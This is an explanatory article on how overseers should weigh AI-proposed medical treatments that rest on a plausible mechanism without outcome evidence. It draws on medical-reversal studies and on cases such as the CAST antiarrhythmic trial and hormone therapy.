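# How overseers should treat AI-proposed interventions that have a plausible mechanism but no outcome evidence

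## What is the difference between a plausible mechanism and outcome evidence?

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that an AI system proposed treating liver scarring with a family of drugs that includes the cancer medicine vorinostat, and explained why this should work. The tests that followed used lab-grown liver tissue, so they don't show whether the drug helps a person with a scarred liver.

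An overseer is the person or body that decides what happens next, such as a doctor, a regulator, a funder or the head of a laboratory. The overseer has a good explanation of why the drug should work, but no record of how people who took it fared compared with people who did not. Getting that record usually takes years. Acting without it may harm patients or waste their time on a useless drug, but if the drug works, waiting means that some patients die who could have been saved. The same problem can arise with any intervention, meaning anything people do to change an outcome, whether a drug, an operation or a policy.

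Overseers faced this problem long before AI, but an AI system can also filter its proposals for plausibility before an overseer sees them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system behind the liver proposal generates hypotheses under default criteria that include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, then ranks them against each other in a tournament. Almost any proposal that survives this process will look plausible, so plausibility won't help an overseer much in telling the good proposals from the bad.

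### The terms, with an invented tablet

Suppose a blood protein, P, stiffens artery walls, and people with stiff arteries have more strokes. A chemist finds a tablet that stops the liver from making P. Should people take it to prevent strokes?

The mechanism is the set of parts and processes through which the tablet is supposed to work: the liver, the protein, the artery wall, and what each does to the next. The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, defines a mechanism as entities and activities, organised in space and time, that interact so as to be associated with some phenomenon, "depending on the milieu". The milieu matters because the same parts can behave differently in someone who is older or taking other drugs.

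Mechanistic reasoning is inference from one of those parts to the next. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as a chain or web of inferences that links the intervention to an outcome patients care about. For the tablet, the chain is roughly that the gut absorbs the drug, the drug reaches the liver, the liver makes less P, the arteries stay supple, and fewer people have strokes. Howick insists that a description of a mechanism, even a true one, is not yet evidence that a treatment works. The reasoner also has to know how the intervention affects every relevant mechanism. If the tablet also makes the kidneys retain salt, blood pressure rises, and the chain from P to strokes, though still true, no longer shows whether the tablet reduces strokes overall.

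A causal chain with experiments behind each link also differs from one that merely sounds convincing, though the two can look identical in writing. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reserves the term "mechanistic reasoning" for claims that rest on evidence of the underlying mechanisms, and excludes stories that are only psychologically compelling.

Outcome evidence comes from comparing people, or cases, with and without the intervention on the result that matters. What counts as mattering? The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator (the FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how an individual "feels, functions or survives". For the tablet this means strokes, disability and death. A comparison of this sort can treat the mechanism as a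 black box. Doctors used aspirin for a century, Howick notes, before anyone identified how it relieves pain. (Philosophers still dispute whether a causal claim needs support of both kinds.)

Strokes are slow to occur, but the level of P in the blood may fall within weeks, so researchers are tempted to measure P instead. P would then be a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result that matters. The FDA-NIH glossary sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanistic rationale and clinical data giving strong evidence that a change in it predicts a specific benefit. The NIH gives the example of antibody levels after hepatitis B vaccination, which predict protection against infection. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data. A "candidate" surrogate is still under evaluation,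 and protein P would start in this category. A fall in P confirms a link in the middle of the chain but adds no evidence for the last link, from P to strokes.

A randomised trial, finally, is a comparison in which chance decides who receives the tablet and who receives something else, often a dummy pill.

### From idea to proof

A new treatment normally goes through a series of tests, and much confusion comes from people treating the results of an early test as if they came from a late one.

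The case for the tablet starts with an argument from the literature. A scientist or an AI system reads published work on P, arteries and the drug, and infers that the tablet might prevent strokes. A good argument shows that the idea fits existing knowledge and deserves a test, but it can't correct errors in the papers it draws on or account for failed experiments that nobody published. Aronson considers mechanisms a fine source of hypotheses, but calls it "a capital mistake" to use them to justify a course of action before showing that the predicted outcome occurs.

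Next, researchers add the drug to liver cells in a dish. If the cells make less P and stay alive, the drug hits its target at a concentration the cells can tolerate. But the dish has no arteries, so the test can't show whether the drug affects how they stiffen. It also can't show how much of a swallowed tablet would reach the liver, because the dish has no gut or kidneys.

An organoid, a miniature tissue grown in a dish, is a closer model of the body. It contains several types of cell in something like their natural arrangement, so it can show effects that depend on cells influencing one another. But it still lacks whole systems. The liver organoids that Guan and colleagues used, for example, have no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases.

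Animal studies test the drug in a whole body. Mice that swallow it absorb it, break it down and suffer its side effects, and researchers can examine their arteries directly afterwards. But results in mice may not hold in people. Guan and colleagues report that in their own field, differences between species in how scarring develops limit what researchers can conclude from animals, and many drugs with promising preclinical results later failed in people.

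Only then do trials in humans begin. The FDA's *Step 3*, the regulator's guide to clinical research, divides those before approval into three phases.

Phase 1 trials test safety. Between 20 and 100 people take the drug over several months while researchers work out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. The participants are usually healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are tested in patients with the cancer being treated. For the tablet, a Phase 1 trial might also show that P falls in humans, but researchers would learn almost nothing about its effect on strokes. An existing drug with a proposed new use has an advantage here because doctors already know a good deal about its side effects. But a risk that a cancer patient accepts for a few months may be unacceptable to a fairly healthy person who would take the drug for twenty years.

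In phase 2 trials, researchers look for the first signs of benefit in up to several hundred people with the condition, over several months to two years. The FDA says these trials "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial". For example, if 2 in 100 people at risk have a stroke each year, a one-year trial with 300 participants will see about six strokes, which is too few to learn much from comparing two groups. So researchers often rely on a surrogate at this stage.

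A Phase 2 trial can mislead even when it examines the diseased organ directly. Gilead's drug selonsertib blocks an enzyme that promotes inflammation and scarring in the liver. Hep magazine reported that a substantial number of patients in a Phase 2 trial had less scarring after taking it. The drug then failed to improve scarring in two Phase 3 trials, one of which had 802 participants.

If the tablet's benefit is confirmed, it will be in Phase 3. The FDA says trials in this phase have 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years. In a four-year trial with 3,000 people, the 1,500 on the dummy pill would have about 120 strokes, and the 1,500 on the tablet would have about 90 if it prevents a quarter of them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, though the margin is smaller than one might expect from a trial of this size. These larger and longer trials also supply most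 of the safety data, but they can miss rare harms. If one taker in 5,000 suffers liver failure, a group of 1,500 takers will most likely include no such case. This is one reason for watching a drug after approval, in what the FDA calls Phase 4 studies. A Phase 3 trial that measures only P is still a trial of a surrogate, however many people take part.

### Why chance should choose

Running a trial may seem wasteful when thousands of people already take a treatment and could be compared with people who don't.

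Even if the tablet does nothing, it could appear to work when doctors compare 1,000 people who chose to take it with 1,000 who did not. People who ask for preventive tablets tend to look after themselves, so the takers might include only 200 smokers, and the others 600. If 2 in 100 non-smokers and 10 in 100 smokers have a stroke during the study period, the takers will have about 36 strokes (16 among the non-smokers and 20 among the smokers) and the others about 68. The tablet would then appear to have prevented nearly half of the strokes expected among the takers.

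Researchers call smoking a confounder here because it differs between the groups and affects the outcome. They can correct for a confounder only if someone recorded it. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, each group has roughly 400 smokers and roughly 52 strokes, and the apparent benefit vanishes. Randomisation also roughly balances diet, income, conscientiousness and whatever else no one thought to measure, and the remaining imbalance shrinks as the groups grow. It removes the bias that comes from people choosing their own treatment, but other errors can still arise later, for example if many patients drop out of one group.

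Hormone therapy after the menopause is the standard real example. Howick recounts how Petitti, Perlman and Sidney compared the records of 2,656 women who took oestrogen with those of 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more, and found apparently lower mortality from every cause except cancer. Other observational studies had similar results, and the benefit seemed plausible because oestrogen was thought to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely. In 2002, a large randomised trial suggested that it caused harm, including from heart disease, where the earlier work had suggested protection.

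Howick admits that it would be circular to trust the trial merely because it contradicted all the other evidence. But in the earlier data, the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. No one thinks oestrogen prevents homicide, so the two groups must have led different lives, and some of those differences presumably affected their hearts too. Some researchers still argue that hormones protect women who take them in their fifties, and many of the trial's participants were over 60. Howick thinks the trial provided enough evidence for the older women.

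### No evidence, and evidence of no effect

"There is no evidence that it works" can mean either that nobody has tested an intervention or that people have tested it thoroughly and found no benefit. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, distinguish practices that good studies have contradicted from those that are unproven or merely aspiring. A new AI proposal is aspiring, and the lack of trials doesn't count for or against it.

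A small trial can measure outcomes and still leave it unclear whether a treatment works. Suppose 5 of 100 people on the tablet have a stroke, against 7 of 100 on the dummy pill. These figures are compatible with a tablet that prevents about three-quarters of strokes, and also with one that doubles them. By the usual convention the difference is "not significant", which a hurried reader takes to mean that the tablet failed. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, consider this misreading of non-significant results a far greater problem than making too much of significant but unimportant ones.

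Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, which promotes systematic reviews of medical research, argues that when a large trial finds no detectable difference, it is fair to say that the treatment "does not work", because any remaining effect must be trivially small.

Compression stockings show both situations in turn. After a stroke, patients who lie still can develop clots in the veins of the leg, and tight stockings should help by keeping the blood moving. National guidelines recommended them, but few trials had tested them in patients with a recent stroke, so there was little outcome evidence either way. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) summarises the trial that changed this. It assigned about 2,500 patients either to thigh-length stockings or to care without them. Clots appeared in 10% of patients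 with stockings and 10.5% of patients without. With that many patients, the result makes it unlikely that stockings prevent more than about three clots per hundred patients. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but these results are a good reason to stop using the stockings for these patients.

### Reversal and replacement

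The stockings are an example of a medical reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues define reversals as practices that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. Cifu and Prasad (2015), in *Medical Debates and Medical Reversal*, define them slightly more narrowly, as practices shown to be inferior to something less intensive or to no intervention. The broader definition makes more sense, since a treatment that costs money, carries risks and adds no benefit is a mistake even if it isn't inferior.

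Medicine also drops treatments that work when better ones become available. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) calls this "replacement" and gives the example of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, alteplase and the newer tenecteplase that replaced it.

For the tablet, replacement would mean that it prevents one stroke in five and a later injection prevents one in three. People who took the tablet in the meantime would still have benefited. Reversal would mean that doctors prescribed it for ten years before a trial found that it worked no better than a dummy pill. Those patients would have had the side effects without any benefit. In UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, Cifu said of reversals, "It's because the practice never worked."

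Only reversals, then, count against the reasoning that brought a treatment into use, and a reversal can happen only after a treatment is in use. A drug that fails its first proper trial, before doctors routinely prescribe it, has cost money and disappointed people, but the system has worked as it should. A reversal usually begins with premature adoption, which means putting an intervention into ordinary practice before outcome evidence justifies it.

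An overseer with a persuasive AI proposal and no trial would want to know how often plausible treatments turn out to be useless or harmful when tested. That rate helps determine how much evidence to require before acting, but it can't settle the matter alone, because requiring more evidence also delays treatments that work. Another question is whether fluent, well-argued explanations lead overseers to adopt treatments sooner than the evidence warrants, since AI systems can now produce such explanations for almost any proposal.

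## How often do established medical practices fail when tested?

Published figures for how often established medical practices fail when tested run from 4% to 54%, and much of that spread comes from how the research teams counted. Nobody keeps a register of plausible medical ideas and what became of them, so several teams have instead read years of leading journals, picked out the studies that tested something doctors were already doing, and counted how often it failed. The spread makes it hard for an overseer to use these counts to get a base rate, meaning the share of similar proposals that turned out to work.

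In the best-known count, *A decade of reversal* (2013) by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues, established practices tested in the New England Journal of Medicine failed about as often as they passed. The team reviewed all 2,044 original articles the journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice already in use. In 146 of the 363 (40.2%), the established practice did no better than a lesser treatment, which the team called a reversal. In 138 (38.0%) it did better, which they called a reaffirmation. The other 79 were inconclusive.

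Some of the same researchers then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Herrera-Perez and colleagues read JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices and 396 reversals.

### A share of what?

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that the 396 reversals make up 13% of all 3,017 randomised trials. That figure understates how often established practices fail when tested, because 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which can't count as reversals. The reversals make up 24% of the remaining 1,644 trials.

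The choice of denominator can change a study's conclusion as well as its reversal rate. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied similar methods to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4%. They take this low percentage as a sign that most cancer practices in use are supported by evidence. But only 495 of the trials tested established practices, so the relevant rate is 13%. The 4% is low mostly because so many cancer trials test something new. The 13% is still lower than the rate in the general journals, which may mean that cancer doctors adopt fewer useless treatments.

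A fourth count comes from outside Prasad's group. In *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis at Western University in Canada, Qureshi (2017) also reviewed the New England Journal, covering 2000 to 2016, and classed 331 of 611 trials of established practices (54%) as reversals. The table compares each team's reversals with three different totals.

| Review | Reversals | Share of all articles read | Share of all tests of a practice, new or established | Share of tests of established practices |
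|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 7% of 2,044 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 6% of 7,036 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 1% of 5,592 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |
| Qureshi | 331 | 9% of 3,560 | 19% of 1,762 | 54% of 611 |

Only the last column is relevant to how often established practices fail. Its figures still range from 13% to 54%, so differences in denominator can't fully explain why the estimates vary.

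### What counts as a failure

Qureshi and Prasad's team reviewed the same journal over mostly the same years, but Qureshi classified 54% of the studies as reversals and Prasad's team classified 40%. Qureshi attributes the difference to the "inconclusive" category, which Prasad's team used for 22% of the studies, while Qureshi's thesis put every trial into one of two categories. The calculation supports this explanation, since excluding the 79 inconclusive studies from *A decade of reversal* raises its share of reversals to 146 out of 284, or 51%.

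Qureshi also uses "reversal" more broadly, to include trials that found a practice was better than doctors thought. These account for 52 of the 331 cases, and they don't show that patients had received a useless treatment. Without them, the failures come to 279 of 611 trials, or 46%.

Even the line between new and established practices is blurry. When Qureshi and a second reader classified the trials separately, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 69%, where 100% is perfect. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could document its use outside research. When the journal's reviewers asked whether this was too permissive, the team conceded that actual use could range from "some use to near total use", so their list can include treatments that only a few doctors offered.

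The rules for deciding that a practice had failed matter more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it measured an outcome such as death or quality of life and did not show a statistically significant advantage. One example is a trial of yearly mammograms for women from about the age of 40, with 160,921 participants. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, and the uncertainty ranged from 34% lower to 4% higher. This result doesn't show that screening saves no lives, and counting it as a failure comes close to the mistake that Altman and Bland warned about. There are other arguments against screening at that age, such as the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. They also listed a sleeping pill after a trial in which only 16 people took it.

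A practice that works can still count as reversed. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one counted as reversed unless it showed a benefit over the other. Knee surgery for a torn cartilage is on the list because it did no better than physical therapy, but it may still be better than no treatment. The list counts trials, so the number of separate practices is somewhat smaller than 396. For example, the 20 examples printed in the article include two trials of the same operation, bypass surgery on a beating heart.

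Qureshi's data weakly suggest that bad trials aren't producing the reversals. Trials with the lowest risk of bias had about twice the odds of contradicting current practice as trials with the highest risk, although the pattern across all the risk categories could be due to chance.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their candidates against systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question. They dropped 19 practices that a review supported. Of the 396 left, reviews confirmed 209 (53%) and were inconclusive about 109 (28%), and the team found no review for the other 78 (20%). A strict reader might accept only the 209 confirmed cases, which are 13% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. Even these confirmations aren't fully independent, because the team counted a review as confirmation only if it included the trial in question.

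Among established practices tested in the major general medical journals, defensible estimates of the share that fail range from about one-eighth to one-half. The low estimate counts only failures supported by a systematic review. The high estimate comes from either excluding inconclusive trials or classifying them as successes or failures.

### From a few journals to all of medicine

These percentages describe the practices that researchers chose to test, not medicine as a whole. A trial is expensive, and an ethics committee will approve it only if there is real doubt about the answer. No one would run a trial that withheld antibiotics from people with bacterial meningitis, for example. The practices that reach a trial are therefore more doubtful than average, so their reversal rate is probably higher than the rate for all of medicine.

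Editors also select which trials to publish, and a trial that overturns something thousands of doctors do is more newsworthy than one that confirms it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices may have shaped their list. When reviewers asked why they had left out the BMJ, another leading general journal, they cited the expense, since reading the three journals had already taken 7,000 hours of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

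But other biases lower the count of failed practices. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published, so every count misses some failures. Other doubtful practices may never be tested because no one who could fund a trial wants one. Companies seem reluctant to retest what they already sell. Industry was the sole funder of 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered in the United States over much of the same period.

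In *Identifying Medical Reversals*, a white paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bolder (2019) estimates that about 20% of current medical practice will eventually be reversed. BMJ Clinical Evidence rated about 3,000 treatments and judged half to be of unknown effectiveness. Bolder multiplies that half by the 40% from *A decade of reversal*. Bolder calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it should be given no more weight than one. It assumes that practices of unknown effectiveness fail as often as those that somebody chose to test, and that the better-supported half never fails. The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs, and falls to 12% if the 24% from the three-journal review replaces the 40%.

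### Failed practices are not failed mechanisms

The reversal reviews count practices that failed, whatever doctors' reasons for adopting them. A convincing mechanism was often one of those reasons but rarely the only one. Bolder writes that reversed practices often became popular because they had a compelling theoretical mechanism and some promising early evidence, such as a few case studies or an observational study. Qureshi, summarising Prasad's team's accounts of their 146 cases, lists a weak evidence base, the support of prominent doctors, and "faith in the pathophysiologic mechanism", meaning the accepted account of how the disease works.

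None of the four reviews sorts its reversals by why doctors adopted the practice. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a smaller study of guidelines for gut and liver diseases. They compared successive versions of guidelines on 129 topics, published between 1990 and 2019, and found 11 cases in which a professional society had withdrawn its earlier advice without recommending a new treatment instead. They also recorded the evidence the society had originally cited.

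Four of the 11 original recommendations cited randomised trials. One of these was for pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis, which reduced deaths in a placebo-controlled trial before later trials found no benefit. Three recommendations cited observational studies, one relied on another organisation's guideline, one cited two animal experiments, and two cited no studies that directly supported the advice. So perhaps three of the 11, the one with animal evidence and the two with no direct evidence, could have rested mainly on reasoning about mechanisms. Eleven cases from one specialty are too few for a percentage, and the evidence a committee cites may not be what persuaded it. Still, they show that some reversed recommendations had support from early trials, so not every reversal is a failure of reasoning about mechanisms.

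The reviews also can't show whether a good mechanism predicts success, because they don't record which practices had one. Suppose that 40 of 100 practices with a good mechanism fail when tested. If 80 of 100 practices with no known mechanism fail, a good mechanism is a valuable sign. If only 40 of them fail, the mechanism adds no information. Better records on the reversed practices alone wouldn't settle this, since most of the 138 practices that passed in *A decade of reversal* presumably had a good mechanism too.

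The 24% or 40% is therefore a poor stand-in for the failure rate of a new AI proposal, and is probably too low.

Established practices had usually passed some informal tests before anyone ran a proper trial. Doctors had tried them on patients, and often somebody had published an encouraging early study. Proposals supported only by a mechanism have passed fewer tests, so they would probably fail more often.

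### Why 5.6% does not mean that 94% fail

A study of Cochrane systematic reviews, which many doctors treat as the standard, gives a much worse figure. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021 and found 1,567 interventions that the reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care.

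Each intervention then had to meet three criteria. First, the evidence on its main outcome had to be rated "high" on GRADE, which rates confidence in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Only 158 interventions (10.1%) met this criterion. Of those, 106 also showed a statistically significant benefit, and the review's authors judged 87 of these (5.6% of all the interventions) to be effective.

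The paper's full title adds "according to high quality evidence", an important qualification because 1,378 of the other 1,480 interventions had no outcome with top-rated evidence. The best rating was moderate for 30.1% of the whole sample, low for 34.0% and very low for 23.8%. A low rating means that the true effect is uncertain, and Howick and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that many interventions "may be beneficial".

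Fifty-two interventions, 3% of the sample, had top-rated evidence on the main outcome but showed no significant benefit. These come closest to proven failures. They make up 33% of the 158 interventions with top-rated evidence, and the other 67% showed a significant benefit. Those 158 aren't typical of medicine either, but the comparison shows that the 5.6% is a poor guide to how often interventions fail.

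The sample may also leave out some of medicine's best treatments because, as Howick and colleagues note, a dramatically effective treatment doesn't need a systematic review. They add that such treatments are very rare. Earlier studies defined good evidence differently, and their estimates of the share of beneficial interventions ranged from 22% to 56%.

The reviews quantified harms for only 577 of the 1,567 interventions (36.8%), and found a statistically significant harm for 127 of those. For most of the interventions, an overseer could not weigh an uncertain benefit against a measured risk.

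### How long failed practices last

Even if doctors dropped a practice as soon as a trial contradicted it, an overseer who approved a plausible treatment too early might wait years to correct the mistake, because the trial tends to come late. Haslam and colleagues found that their 64 cancer practices had been in use for a median of nine years before the contradicting trial, with a range of one to 50 years. These are minimum figures, because the team counted from the earliest use it could document.

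Whether clinicians abandon a practice after it fails a trial is harder to measure. Bolder reports that Niven and colleagues found 43 different terms for abandoning a practice, which makes the studies hard to find. Two well-documented cases suggest that the use of a practice may change little for years after a negative trial.

The 2007 COURAGE trial studied patients with stable angina, a predictable chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. It found that routinely opening the arteries, usually with a small tube called a stent, was no better than starting with drugs. Prasad and Ioannidis report that the number of these procedures in the United States fell by 13% in the following month but returned to its earlier level by 2010. National totals are an imprecise measure because they may include patients who needed the procedure, but they show no lasting decline.

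The other case is a monitor that reads brain activity during surgery, intended to stop patients from waking under anaesthetic. About half of American operating rooms had one by July 2007, according to Bolder. Trials in 2008 and 2011, with about 8,000 patients in total, found it no better at preventing awareness than tracking the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, anaesthetists still used the monitor in about 53% of operations between January 2013 and October 2014.

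Hospitals that had already bought the monitors had some reason to keep using them. An earlier trial with 2,463 patients had found that the monitor cut awareness by 82% compared with routine care. The later trials compared it with a good alternative, so they didn't show that it was useless. There is also some evidence that patients wake two or three minutes sooner with it.

Supporters of a contradicted practice can usually find reasons to defend it. Prasad and Ioannidis describe supporters pointing to less important outcomes, singling out subgroups of patients who seemed to benefit, or running new trials against weak comparisons. Bolder notes that the better alternative to a reversed practice is often an older treatment or nothing at all, so the financial incentives differ from those that help a new product replace an old one.

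Official advice can be just as slow to change. In the 11 cases that Gholami and colleagues found, guidelines withdrew advice 4 to 15 years after first giving it, with a median of 6 years. Some of that time passed before the contradicting evidence existed, so it isn't all delay. But doctors who followed the old advice had official backing throughout.

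## Why do plausible mechanisms lead to wrong predictions?

To find where the reasoning behind a failed practice went wrong, one has to trace that practice from intervention to outcome and check what people knew about each step at the time. Counts of reversals can't show this. The reasoning behind drugs for irregular heartbeats, hormones to prevent heart disease, and the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts went wrong at different steps.

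### Fewer extra beats, more deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping and soon kills. Doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s they widely prescribed drugs that suppress them.

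Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning that the gut would absorb the drug, the blood would carry it to the heart, the drug would change the heart's electrical behaviour, extra beats would become rarer, and fewer patients would die.

The evidence was good for every link but the last. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 to 95% of a swallowed dose of flecainide, one of these drugs, reaches the blood. The drug slows electrical signals by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. Heart recordings confirmed that extra beats became rarer. But the case that extra beats cause deaths rested largely on correlations. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) quotes Howick's summary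 that population studies associated 25 to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths with irregular rhythms. That association doesn't show that removing the extra beats would prevent the deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this last link. It recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. It first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because they had already suppressed extra beats in every patient who was randomised.

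The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent fatal rhythms, but 33 patients taking them died of one or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so even a doctor who watched patients closely would have had little warning.

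*Premature ventricular contractions*, a 2026 review, describes a disagreement among reviewers in the early 1990s about whether extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart or part of the process that kills. If they were only a sign, suppressing them should not have changed the death rate. These drugs raised it, so they must also have acted through a pathway that nobody had included in the proposed causal chain.

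Karakasis and colleagues think the slowing of signals that suppresses extra beats probably also caused the harm. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can die out in one patch, travel around it, re-enter tissue that has just recovered and keep circulating. Experiments in dogs fit this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide, reports that the drug caused dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment concentrations in dogs whose heart muscle was acutely short of blood. In dogs with healed damage, the drug caused these rhythms at concentrations about 20 times higher.

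The CAST results provide some support too. Non-Q-wave heart attacks often leave living muscle with a poor blood supply. According to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had this type of heart attack, and by only 1.7 in the others. This explanation is convincing, but it came after the deaths, and the investigators still described the mechanism as unknown in their fuller report on the trial.

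A small trial had produced a warning years earlier. In *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (James Lind Library, 2015), John Hampton describes testing a similar drug, lorcainide, in the early 1980s. Serious rhythm disturbances became less frequent, as hoped, but 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in fifty trials. The team still attributed it to chance, because they had set out to study rhythms rather than deaths and saw no pattern in the causes of death. Several journals rejected the paper, which wasn't published until 1993.

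Hampton's team had also lost interest in beta-blockers, another family of heart drugs, when they found that these had little effect on rhythm disturbances after a heart attack. The same theory that had led the team to a drug that probably killed people had therefore made them lose interest in drugs that turned out to reduce deaths in these patients.

*Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, cites an estimate that heart rhythm drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use. The estimate is rough because it depends on how many users resembled the patients in the trials. As early as 1983, a review of the trials had found no sign that the drugs reduced deaths.

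### Hormones to prevent heart disease

In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestin (a synthetic hormone that protects the lining of the womb), according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Many hoped that oestrogen's supposed effects on blood fats, blood vessels and clotting would protect them from heart disease.

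The case for hormone therapy was stronger than the case for the rhythm drugs because several kinds of evidence agreed. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) lists trials with encouraging results for blood fats, experiments in other primates, and many observational studies that suggested a 40 to 50% lower risk of heart disease.

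The investigators randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a womb, assigning 8,506 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. The trial was planned to last 8.5 years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancers had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

| Outcome | Change in risk with hormones (95% range) | Cases per 10,000 women per year |
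|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 29% higher (2% to 63% higher) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 41% higher (7% to 85% higher) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 113% higher (39% to 225% higher) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 26% higher (0% to 59% higher) | 8 more |
| Bowel cancer | 37% lower (8% to 57% lower) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 34% lower (2% to 55% lower) | 5 fewer |

Total deaths were about the same in both groups. The ranges in the table don't account for the many times the investigators looked at the data, so the rise in heart disease is less certain than it appears. But a 40 to 50% fall in heart disease is far outside its range.

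The theory failed most clearly on clotting. Its supporters expected fewer clots, but clots in the lung roughly doubled. Blood fats may really have improved, but with too little benefit to offset this. The progestin was not entirely to blame, because a parallel trial gave oestrogen alone to women without a womb. According to the FDA's 2025 summary, that trial showed more strokes and no evidence of protection against coronary disease after about seven years.

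While the Women's Health Initiative was under way, a separate trial of the same tablet in 2,763 women with existing heart disease showed no overall benefit and an apparent rise in heart disease during the first year. Some researchers then defended the theory by suggesting that the early harm was confined to women whose hearts were already diseased. This was reasonable, but hormones also failed to protect the women in the Women's Health Initiative, only 7.7% of whom reported earlier cardiovascular disease.

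### Does timing rescue the theory?

Under the timing hypothesis, the one reply that has not been refuted, hormones protect the heart only if women start them in their fifties or soon after menopause. The usual biological explanation is that oestrogen helps keep healthy arteries healthy but can't repair arteries already clogged with fatty deposits and may even destabilise them.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit in younger women. Its participants were 63 on average, whereas American women reach menopause at 51 on average, and only a third of the participants were in their fifties. Heart attacks are rarer at that age, so these women probably contributed few of the trial's 286 cases of heart disease. But a small subgroup can also show an apparent benefit by chance, and researchers proposed the hypothesis to reconcile results they already had. It remains another plausible mechanism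 until its own trials test it with heart attacks as the outcome.

The FDA gave considerable weight to age when it changed its advice. In November 2025 it asked manufacturers to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. It kept the information about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer elsewhere in the labels of products that act on the whole body. For those products that contain only oestrogen, it also kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The new labels include advice to consider starting treatment before 60, or within ten years of menopause, for women with moderate to severe hot flushes.

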